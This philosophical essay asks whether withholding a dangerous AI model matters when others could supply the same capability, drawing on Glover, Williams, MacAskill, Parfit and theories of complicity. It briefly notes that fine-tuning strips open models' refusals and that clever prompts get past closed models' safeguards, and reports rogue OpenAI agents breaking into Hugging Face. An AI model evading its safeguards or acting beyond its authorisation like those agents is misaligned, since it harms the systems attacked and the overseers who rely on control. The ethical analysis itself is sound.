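# Withholding or openly releasing dangerous AI capabilities when others can supply them: does it make a moral difference?

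## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

According to the no-difference argument, if the same outcome would come about without an act, the act is permissible, or at least there is no point in refusing to do it. People reason this way about eating meat, driving a large car, buying clothes from sweatshops and taking jobs in weapons laboratories. In artificial intelligence, the argument comes up when a company has built a model that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The company might keep the model to itself, give it to a few vetted users, sell access to it, or publish it for anyone to download. If it leans towards caution, somebody is likely to object that holding back changes nothing because others can supply the same capability.

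Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning long before AI companies existed. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, opens with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover, a British philosopher, grants that the scientist is right about this but still finds the argument peculiar.

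The scientist's remark combines the factual claim that nothing changes if he holds back with the moral claim that, if nothing changes, he does nothing wrong. A person can reject either claim and accept the other. An engineer who thinks every rival is two years behind will reject the factual claim and may never need an opinion on the moral one. Someone who thinks it wrong to sell a gun to a would-be murderer, even when the shop next door sells an identical one, rejects the moral claim whether or not the factual one is true. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, treated the two claims separately in a report on published AI models. It measured the risk such models add to what already exists, but warned that the presence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

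The factual claim is easy to accept too quickly. Hackers will attack hospitals whatever a given company does, but the company's choice may still affect how many hospitals they attack. Venkatesh (2023) points out in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that a problem can vary in severity even if it persists. Glover calls a closely related mistake a "size illusion". *Making No Difference* (2019), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, gives the example of a donor who infers from "my gift won't end the famine" that "my gift won't make a significant difference to anyone".

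Venkatesh also distinguishes acts with tiny effects from acts that someone else would have done instead. He calls the second situation pre-emption, and such an act may have enormous effects. Publishing a powerful AI model is usually like this. People agree that it affects the world but disagree about whether someone else would have done the same.

### Releasing a model, and trying to take it back

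A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the expensive process of finding those numbers. A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer therefore keeps some power over how people use the model. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. But users can sometimes get past a closed model's refusals with a cleverly written prompt, according to the NTIA report.

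An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most are not fully "open source", since their developers keep the training data and code private. Users can change the model through fine-tuning, a round of extra training on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch, and it can remove the model's refusals along with anything else the user dislikes. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version, which users may not adopt.

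The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it.

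A company that withholds a model can release it later, but it cannot take back a release. Releasing the model also creates another source that the next developer can cite to defend its own release. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

"Dangerous capability" here means substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups with links to governments already use AI tools in cyber operations, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The amount of harm also depends on defences. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that openly releasing models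 that make bioweapons easier to build would cause many deaths. It argues that better screening of DNA orders would reduce the number of deaths, and that far stronger biodefence could eventually remove the risk.

Openness also has large benefits, which need to be weighed against its risks. Researchers can study and test an open-weight model directly. Groups that could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and hospitals can run it without sending patient data to an outside company. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure with too much power. When rogue OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the platform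 defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, a technology executive told Cybernews (*Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*).

The two camps agree on much of this. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. *Our position on open-weights models*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both camps also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell products built on or around open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed laboratories stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of their open competitors.

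### Who else could supply it

A substitute is another source of the same capability, or nearly the same. "Someone else will supply it" can describe three quite different situations:

- The substitute already exists. A company is about to publish a model that finds flaws in software, and an equally good one is already free to download.
- The substitute appears only because the agent refuses. A spy agency wants a hacking tool, one contractor turns the work down, and the agency hires the next bidder.
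- The substitute arrives later whatever the agent does. A rival is training a comparable model and will publish it next spring.

If an equal model is already freely available, a new release gives attackers a second source when one was enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each source is sufficient and so neither is necessary. The contractor's refusal does change who builds the tool, and perhaps how well. A company whose rival will release in spring can delay attackers' access by some months if it holds back. Anyone who defends publishing now because the rival will publish in spring therefore concedes that holding back makes a difference, and should be arguing about how much those months matter. In AI the delay is often short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the best open-weight models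 trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

Substitutes can also be imperfect. One might cost more to run, require more skill, have safeguards that are harder to remove, or reach far fewer users. MacAskill (2014) gives an example from charity work in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie would save ten lives a week in a job, and the person who would otherwise get it would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week by taking it. The same subtraction applies to harm. If a rival's model would enable nine-tenths of the damage, a developer who publishes first is responsible, in this sense, for the remaining tenth.

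Even that subtraction may be too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, objects that replacements form a chain. Whoever takes the job Sophie declines leaves another job open, a third person fills that one, and each step has consequences. The contractor who picks up the spy agency's order may likewise have to drop other work, which could have been better or worse for the world. The claim that someone else would have done it is a forecast, and it needs evidence. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had itself promoted the idea of replaceability, that someone else would fill a role one declines, but its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) cautioned that confidently claiming low impact on these grounds takes much more detailed analysis.

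### Measuring the difference

The quantity at issue is the counterfactual difference:

**counterfactual difference = outcome if the agent acts − outcome if the agent does not**

Both outcomes include everyone else's responses. A rival may supply the capability after a refusal, publish sooner because of a release, or hold back because a competitor did. Glover calls effects that build on themselves in this way "spirals". His example is a political party that loses support because it has already lost support.

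Suppose that a company has a model which, once published, would enable 10 serious break-ins a month. All the numbers here are invented. Over two years, publishing leads to 240 break-ins. If the company withholds the model, the expected number depends on the substitute:

**expected break-ins = 10 × *p* × *q* × (24 − *L*)**

Here *p* is the probability that a substitute appears, *L* is the number of months before it does, and *q* is how much harm the substitute enables each month compared with the company's model. For simplicity, we assume that once the company's model is out, a rival's model adds no further harm.

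| Substitute (invented figures) | Break-ins if published | Expected break-ins if withheld | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal and already available | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Equal, certain to arrive after 6 months | 240 | 180 | 60 |
| Equal, certain to arrive after 12 months | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Equal, 50% likely to arrive after 6 months | 240 | 90 | 150 |
| Half as harmful, 50% likely to arrive after 12 months | 240 | 30 | 210 |
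| None within two years | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Appears at once because the company refused, and is 25% more harmful | 240 | 300 | −60 |

The difference is zero only when the substitute is equal, certain and immediate. It grows as the substitute becomes later, less likely or less useful to attackers, and a six-month lag is enough to make 60 break-ins attributable to the company. The case for going ahead is strongest in the last row, where refusing would bring in a more reckless supplier and so make things worse. In that case, the factual claim understates the case for acting.

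The results of these sums depend partly on the two-year window. The value of a six-month delay depends heavily on whether defenders use it to repair their systems. If attackers would do the same damage in the first two years after the capability appears, whenever that is, the delay mostly postpones the damage. If defenders use the time for repairs, the delay prevents some of the damage, and may prevent a good deal, because defences are weakest in the early months.

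The calculations also leave out the benefits of release. If an equally good open-weight model already exists, researchers and hospitals can use that one, so a new release does little extra good for them. A developer who takes the existing model into account when estimating the harm of a release must also do so when estimating the benefits.

Act-consequentialism holds that an act's moral status depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes. On this view, an act that really makes no difference is not wrong. Other views can still count such an act as wrong. Some include agent-relative constraints, which are rules against doing something oneself even when doing it would not worsen the outcome, and some give independent weight to a person's integrity.

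## The chemist offered a weapons job: when a refusal only brings in a replacement

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, which limits the jobs he can take. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses. He also knows that the post would otherwise go to another young chemist, who has no scruples about the work and would probably push it along faster. He is offering George the job partly because this man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

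The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). J. J. C. Smart defends the theory in the other half. Act-utilitarianism is the form of act-consequentialism that measures outcomes by everyone's welfare. It clearly supports accepting the job, because George's family would have the income it needs and the research would go more slowly than if he refused. Williams thinks a utilitarian would find this choice obviously right.

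Most no-difference arguments excuse an act because it does no extra harm. The older chemist has a stronger argument, because George's substitute would be worse than George. Refusing therefore makes things worse, partly for whoever the weapons might one day kill.

Williams pairs George with Jim, a traveller on a botanical expedition who walks into a small South American town as soldiers prepare to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives are begging Jim to accept. Utilitarians again quickly conclude that he should, and Williams thinks they are probably right about Jim but wrong about George.

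### Responsibility and integrity

Williams criticizes an idea he calls negative responsibility. Suppose George refuses the job, knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome than taking it. Consequentialists hold him responsible for that outcome because he could have prevented it. Williams accepts that this is true in some sense, but he objects to describing Jim as having an effect on the world through Pedro. Pedro has plans of his own, and Jim's refusal merely leaves him free to carry them out. Likewise, if George turns down the post, the eager rival chemist does the research because he himself wants to.

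Williams's objection from integrity starts from the fact that people have commitments, which he distinguishes from tastes and ordinary wants. Someone may build a life around a person, a career or a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological weapons. A utilitarian has to treat such a commitment as one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and give it up whenever doing so would increase total satisfaction. That total depends heavily on what other people want. On this view, George ought to work on weapons he detests because another chemist is eager to work on them, and if the other man lost interest, George's duty might disappear. Williams finds it absurd to demand that a person set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, and he calls the demand an attack on the person's integrity "in the most literal sense".

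Williams's objection doesn't depend on George being miserable. He argues that a consistent utilitarian should give that misery no weight. If accepting is otherwise the best choice, then by utilitarian standards George's guilt rests on a moral error, and a utilitarian who counts distress of that kind must also count the distress of bigots who can't bear having a harmless minority in their town. George himself regards his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, rather than as an unpleasant experience to be counted among the consequences.

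Williams only partly explains why Jim may shoot while George should refuse. He suggests it may matter that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim, while the laboratory's victims are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. He also wonders how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, in which case Jim's reluctance would carry less weight. He writes that it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian solution is wrong in George's case, but he gives little argument for this.

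Some philosophers would reach the same verdict by appealing to an agent-relative constraint. The University of Oxford's *Philosophy 128* (2024), a reading list for a course in practical ethics, attributes such constraints to common-sense moral thinking. A constraint against helping to make weapons of mass killing would forbid George to take the job no matter how zealous his rival was. Williams doesn't rely on such a rule. He thinks the related distinction between acting and letting things happen has great moral significance but is unclear and fails in the hardest cases.

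A constraint also applies to everyone, including the keen rival, whereas integrity gives a reason to refuse only to chemists who, like George, care about chemical weapons. If integrity were the only objection to the job, a chemist with no scruples would do nothing wrong by taking it, which seems backwards. So anyone who thinks the rival does wrong needs a constraint, or some other objection to the work itself.

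### Effects that the simple sums leave out

Utilitarians needn't accept that George should take the job, because they can argue that the calculation leaves out some effects. Williams considers whether George would set a bad example, but dismisses the idea because George isn't a public enough figure for anyone to follow him. Glover, who shares the utilitarian's interest in outcomes, takes side effects more seriously and lists several that apply to his own example of a weapons scientist.

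One of them is the other work the scientist could do. If he refuses the weapons post, he can look for something more useful. The other applicants probably don't choose their research for its social value, so they would be unlikely to find work as useful if he took the post instead.

If a respected scientist takes the job, weapons research looks a little more respectable to colleagues. Glover argues that even if anyone who took the job would lend the research this respectability, refusing on principle still does some good. A scientist who turns the job down on moral grounds may slightly improve the moral climate of the profession, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. An applicant who fails to get the post will grumble about the shortage of jobs in science, which does nothing to discredit weapons research.

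The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar refusal after the Second World War, when a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of an earlier paper. Wiener declined because he didn't want to help with military work, though he admitted that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. The refusal was therefore almost useless for keeping the paper from the company. But Wiener sent his reply to *The Atlantic Monthly* so that other scientists would know his decision and could think about what they would do. Glover (1975) writes in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

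The remaining side effects Glover describes fall on the scientist himself. Suppose he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting sacked. He would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine dishonesty to one part of their lives. He may also come to feel disgusted with himself, and going over his reasons won't remove that feeling. Glover thinks this matters because people who lose their self-respect find it harder to act morally.

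These are good reasons for most scientists to refuse, but Glover concedes that they won't always be enough. He imagines a scientist in nearly the same position as George, with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work.

Consequentialists face a further difficulty if many chemists are in George's position. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism, points out that they might all accept weapons posts to keep out somebody worse. Reluctant chemists would then fill the laboratories, each correctly judging that accepting does some good, and the weapons would still get made. If they had all refused, there might have been no programme.

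A rule-utilitarian, who asks which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them, can tell every chemist to stay out of weapons research. Smart calls this kind of obedience rule worship, because he sees no reason to obey a rule meant to make people better off when you know that obeying it won't. The rule could exempt chemists whose acceptance would improve the outcome, but every reluctant chemist would qualify, so the original problem would return. Telling George to play his part in whichever pattern of behaviour would be best for everyone doesn't help much either. Venkatesh observes that the best pattern seems to be the one in which every chemist except George refuses, because the programme collapses and George's children still get fed. Every other chemist can say the same about himself. Venkatesh proposes a collectivist form of utilitarianism, which looks at what people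 can do as groups.

### "Not through me"

In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person can refuse to take part in lies. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, he said, but not through that person. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and thinks it is what many people have in mind when they reject the weapons scientist's excuse. Somebody who follows it needn't think an act is wrong regardless of its effects. He may object to chemical weapons only because of what they do to people, and still refuse to make them himself.

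Glover's main complaint is that if George refuses and his rival speeds up the research, George keeps his hands clean while the eventual victims suffer for it. Glover compares him to the old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who once gave a beggar an onion. After her death, an angel uses the onion to pull her out of a burning lake. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it snaps.

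Glover also denies that people lose their integrity whenever they override a moral feeling. An atheist with a strict religious upbringing may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday morning, and is right to ignore the guilt. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may think about medical research and decide that the first reaction went too far. Feelings conflict, and setting some aside to make sense of the rest doesn't turn a person into someone else. He also suspects that the principle appeals to people partly because they admire Solzhenitsyn's courage and take that as a reason to think his way of deciding is correct. But one can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he ought to have done it.

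Williams (2022), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an online copy of a 1970s reply to Glover, accepts that people can care too much about their own virtue. He distinguishes acting out of love for Isolde from acting out of concern for one's image as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can have the same fault if they care more about seeing themselves as benevolent than about the people they help. Someone who says "not through me" may or may not be motivated by self-image. George might say it because he fears contamination, or because he hates what nerve gas does to people, in which case his attention is on those people.

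Williams also questions whether one can admire George's character and condemn his refusal. Suppose it is good that some people recoil from weapons work, even though they will sometimes refuse it when accepting would have had better results. A utilitarian can call the refusal a mistake. But he can't mean that George should have deliberated better, or that parents should raise children who wouldn't make this mistake, because he has agreed that it is good for some people to be like George. Williams thinks this leaves little of the criticism.

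This seems to me the right place to separate two questions that the dispute runs together.

Williams makes a good case that George's refusal shows no fault of character. It is harder to say whether he chose rightly, because anyone harmed by his replacement's faster research would have reason to wish he had accepted, however good his motives were.

### Taking part without making a difference

Theories of complicity offer an objection to taking the job that depends neither on George's deepest commitments nor on the difference he makes. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their own part makes. By taking part, he means acting with the intention of doing one's share of what the group is doing. Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which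 thousands of airmen carried out. The city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown, but each flew in order to do his part in the raid.

George would count as a participant on this account if he took the job and did the work his managers set him, even if he disliked the weapons. It is less clear whether he would count as one if he joined to slow the research down, since his purpose would then conflict with the laboratory's.

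Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put less weight on shared intentions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In their view, a person is complicit if he voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or ought to know, that he is doing so. His contribution has to be causal, but the wrong might have happened without it. How much he is to blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly he contributed, how central his contribution was and whether he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. So if George and his rival did the same experiments, George would be less to blame, because he is desperate for work and hates the project.

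Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it. One of their examples is the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps after the 1994 genocide, whose supplies kept refugees alive but also helped the killers who controlled the camps. A defender of George could likewise argue that taking the job would make him complicit but that slowing the research might justify it. The defender couldn't argue that George avoids complicity because the keen rival would otherwise take the job.

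### Will someone else really take the job?

MacAskill turns the older chemist's reasoning into general careers advice. He argues that it is often ethically better to take a lucrative but controversial job and give much of the money away than to take a harmless job that pays less. He counts work in petrochemicals and the arms industry as controversial, but excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing.

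Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to donate her salary. The company's emissions harm people, but another engineer in her place would have produced at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill writes that the supposed victims, if asked, would all tell her to take it. Sometimes a replacement would have harmed different people, as when another trader would have speculated on different crops. MacAskill thinks the job can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker either does less harm than the replacement or does enough good to outweigh the harm.

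MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who supplied the Nazis from factories he deliberately ran less efficiently than someone else would have, and saved 1,200 Jews. Schindler is a serious problem for the view that working for an evil organisation is always wrong. But he controlled a factory and could use it to protect particular people. A junior chemist has much less power and can easily lose his job if he works slowly. MacAskill also grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, but replies that many graduates have no deep commitment against the careers he recommends, and that others have misunderstood what their commitments require. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for a capitalist firm to pay for Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

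All this depends on whether someone else would take the job if George refused. Williams stipulates that George's rival certainly would, and he calls it a cop-out to pretend that such choices never arise. That is fair in a thought experiment, but a real chemist has to ask how the older man knows what the rival would do. 80,000 Hours recommends asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and notes that someone who fits a job well is probably not very replaceable.

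MacAskill himself supplies a reason for doubt. He says that controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them. But if reluctance pushes up wages, then refusals have an effect, since employers who must pay more for each chemist can usually afford fewer. In a simple model of supply and demand, the average effect of one person withdrawing from the market is:

**jobs lost per refusal = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)**

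Here *d* is the percentage by which employers cut posts when wages rise by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which the number of willing applicants grows. With invented figures of 0.5 for *d* and 2 for *s*, each refusal removes a fifth of a job on average. The average is zero only if employers will pay any wage to fill their posts, or if the supply of applicants at the current wage is unlimited.

The chance that the post stays empty may be enough to change the verdict. If George's replacement would do 25% more damage than George, but one refusal in five leaves the post empty, the expected damage after a refusal is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times what George would do, so the two effects cancel out. If the replacement is slightly less zealous, or the post is slightly more likely to stay empty, refusing is better for the weapons' potential victims than accepting. This calculation leaves out George's family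 and his influence on other chemists, who may refuse because he did.

Governments that sell weapons use the same argument as the older chemist. Glover mentions British arms sales to South Africa, which people defended by saying that another country would make them if Britain didn't. The history partly supports this defence. After Britain restricted its sales in 1964, France became South Africa's main supplier and sold it fighter aircraft, helicopters and submarines. But suppliers became harder to replace as more countries refused. In 1977 the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory, and France cancelled the delivery of submarines it was already building. South Africa expanded its own arms industry, got help covertly from Israel and rebuilt old French fighters when it couldn't buy new ones. So the defence was roughly right about a single refusal in 1964 and much less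 so about a joint refusal in 1977. This case suggests that "someone else will sell them" can be true of each seller for years and later become false, but it can't establish how often other suppliers step in or whether Britain's earlier refusal made the embargo more likely.

### From the weapons laboratory to the AI developer

In AI, the person most like George is an engineer who joins a company she considers reckless because whoever else took the job would be less careful. Almost everything above applies to her. Companies reason similarly when they justify building advanced models by pointing to less cautious rivals. A company deciding whether to publish a dangerous model is less like George.

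Integrity is a weaker reason for a company than for a person, because a company has no life of its own to build around preventing harm, though its employees may have built theirs that way. Williams separates George's problem from that of politicians, who act for others and whose supporters expect results. Executives who answer to customers, investors and the public seem closer to the politicians. On the other hand, Williams could ignore the example George sets because nobody is watching George. Competitors and governments watch a leading AI company closely, so the effects on others that Glover describes should count for much more.

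George's case also differs from open release in the kind of complicity involved. George would be participating in Kutz's sense, because he would be doing his share of the laboratory's project. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no joint project with a stranger who later uses them to attack a hospital. Lepora and Goodin's account fits the developer better, since it requires only a knowing contribution. However, it is debatable how much a developer knows about a wrong that nobody has yet planned.

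*No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, by Forge, offers a principle that fits the case more closely: it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. Forge applies this to weapons researchers even if nobody gets hurt in their laboratories, because they produce designs that outlast the emergency that justified them and pass out of their control. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed a rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union, and sixty years later insurgents were using it to kill civilians in Iraq. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and the United States dropped it on Japan. Published model weights are similar because anybody can copy them indefinitely. But they also have many peaceful uses, whereas a weapon exists to kill and destroy, so an AI developer has a stronger defence than a weapons researcher. Forge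 suggests that weapons researchers keep the patents on their work and license it only while a threat lasts. He admits that this may be utopian, but a developer that keeps a model on its own computers has roughly that kind of control.

George can also change his mind after taking the job. He can slow down, warn people about what he sees or resign, and he can influence the research for as long as he stays. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse its decision in the same way, because it can't recall them.

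The older chemist's best argument is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so if George fills it, the zealous rival can't. Of his arguments, this one applies least well to releasing a model, because a less careful competitor can still release its own the next day, and attackers can then choose between the two. To use this argument, a developer would have to show that its release makes the competitor's less likely or less harmful, perhaps by taking away the attention that a first release attracts. Otherwise it can say only that the harm would have happened anyway, which is a weaker reason than the one George had.

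## The thousand torturers: when each act is too small or unnecessary to matter

George and his rival can't both do the damage, because the laboratory has only one vacancy. Often, though, several people can all do the same harmful thing, and each can say that, given what the others do, his own part changes nothing.

Glover invented a story about a village to show what is wrong with this excuse. A hundred armed bandits arrive while a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits are hungry again, but now they have moral doubts about taking the food. They notice that each plate holds a hundred baked beans and that nobody would miss the slight pleasure of eating one bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers again go without lunch. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's ending, in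 which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

The plates held 10,000 beans, and each bandit ate 100 on each raid. The second week differed only in that he spread the loss over more people. Glover concludes that harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the noticeable harm. This idea appears in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) as the Principle of Divisibility. Each bandit on the second raid took one-hundredth of each of 100 lunches, or one lunch in total.

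In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but neither contribution was small. Each man did everything needed to kill the victim, and his shot was unnecessary only because the other man fired too.

People say "it makes no difference" in both situations, but the problems are separate. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, so adding up the tiny losses is a good answer to him: he took a whole lunch's worth. That answer doesn't work for the gunman, because the victim would have died even if he had stayed at home, and his restraint would have prevented none of the harm.

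Both problems can arise in a single case. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, tormented by thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will be taken to them. The men will share the water equally. While the cart has room, every pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he drinks but may not notice. Once the cart is full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow down the drain, which helps no one.

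Venkatesh observes that much of the recent literature has concentrated on whether tiny contributions have any expected effect. Philosophers have also tried to apply the same arguments to large acts, such as publishing a powerful model, but some of these arguments work for only one kind of act.

### A thousand switches

Parfit's most famous example has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, who begin each day in mild pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel any single turn, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. Each still makes a thousand turns a day, and the victims suffer as much as before. But a torturer can now say that no victim would notice if he didn't press his button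 that day.

It would be absurd to find these torturers innocent, and Parfit offers two explanations of why they are guilty. The simpler one is the same as for the bandits. Each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is as large as when he tormented one person. This requires that pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to tell. Many people think that makes no sense, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

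But it is hard to deny. If pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice, then a victim is no worse off after one turn than after none, no worse off after two than after one, and so on. If "no worse off than" carries over from each step to the next, he is no worse off after a thousand turns than he was at the start, which is plainly false. So either pain can worsen unnoticeably or the comparison doesn't carry over. Parfit, who gives the argument in terms of thirst, accepts that pain can worsen unnoticeably. He says that people often make small mistakes about their own experiences, and that there is no reason they couldn't make them about how bad a pain is.

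The other explanation appeals to what the torturers do together. Parfit preferred it in 1984, partly because of a case in which only one torturer turns up for work. Natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would. He presses his button, which has the same effect as the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day. Parfit is inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree. If they are right, the same effect can't be what makes a press wrong on an ordinary day. Appealing to what the group does avoids this dispute.

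### Five mistakes and a principle about sets of acts

The torturers' excuse is one of five errors that Parfit calls mistakes in moral mathematics:

1. dividing a joint result equally among the people who produced it, and treating each share as what one person achieved;
2. assuming that an act can be wrong because of effects only if they are the effects of that particular act;
3. ignoring very small chances of very large effects;
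4. ignoring very small effects on very many people;
5. ignoring effects because nobody could notice them.

Crediting each person with an equal share of a joint result can favour the worse choice. Suppose a hundred trapped miners can escape if four people stand on a platform that works a lift. Four volunteers are ready, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she joins, her equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, which is more than ten, so counting by shares favours joining. But the four can save the miners without her, so if she joins, the ten die and no one extra is saved. She should compare how many people will live if she joins with how many will live if she goes elsewhere.

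Ignoring small chances is a mistake in elections. Parfit uses an estimate that a vote in a large, closely fought American state has one chance in a hundred million of deciding who becomes president. With two hundred million Americans at the time, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was 200 million ÷ 100 million = 2 times the average benefit per American. So voting was worthwhile, from an impartial point of view, if the average American would gain more than half of what the voter gave up by voting.

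The case of the two gunmen needs a different explanation. In Parfit's strict sense, someone harms a victim only if the victim would otherwise have been better off. Neither gunman harms the man in this sense, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. But Parfit holds that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The gunmen together harmed the man, because he would have lived if neither had fired.

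This needs some limit on who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. So Parfit adds the condition that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Neither gunman meets this condition on his own, because the other's bullet would still have killed the victim, but the two together do. Astaire is excluded because the group is larger than it needs to be with him in it.

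The condition gives a less obvious result in a pair of poisoning cases. In both, one man tricks a victim into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second man kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first version, the second man would have killed him anyway. Neither man could have saved the victim by holding back alone, so both are in the group. In the second version, the second man acts only because the victim is already dying and because he can save somebody else's life by a method that kills the victim as a side effect. Nobody would have killed the victim if the poisoner had not acted, so the poisoner makes up the smallest group by himself. Parfit thinks the second man did what he ought to have done in this version. The second man's guilt thus depends on whether he would have killed the victim without the poisoning, even though he does the same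 thing to the victim in both versions.

Sometimes the condition picks out no single group. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, any two of them could have left the miners to drown by staying away, and there are ten such pairs. Parfit deals with surplus helpers by adding that a person has no moral reason to join a group that he believes is already large enough, or will be too large if he joins.

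He states this rule for benefits, and extending it to harms would be awkward. If nobody had a reason to stay out of a group already large enough to do the damage, every member of a firing squad who trusted the others to shoot would have an excuse. Parfit meant his principle about sets to block that excuse. But someone who judges acts by their consequences will ask why an unneeded killer does wrong when an unneeded rescuer only wastes his time.

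### When the group does wrong and no member does

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a different treatment in "Group Morality". He accepts that the outcome was terrible and that neither gunman's act made it worse, and concludes that the group acted wrongly although neither member did. This is consistent, since people who are each weak may be strong together. The gunmen could have left the victim alive as a pair, but neither could have done so alone.

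Jackson's essay persuaded Parfit to withdraw the principle about sets of acts. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) admits that "the mistake was mine" and argues that a consequentialist never needs to condemn an individual's act because of what a group does.

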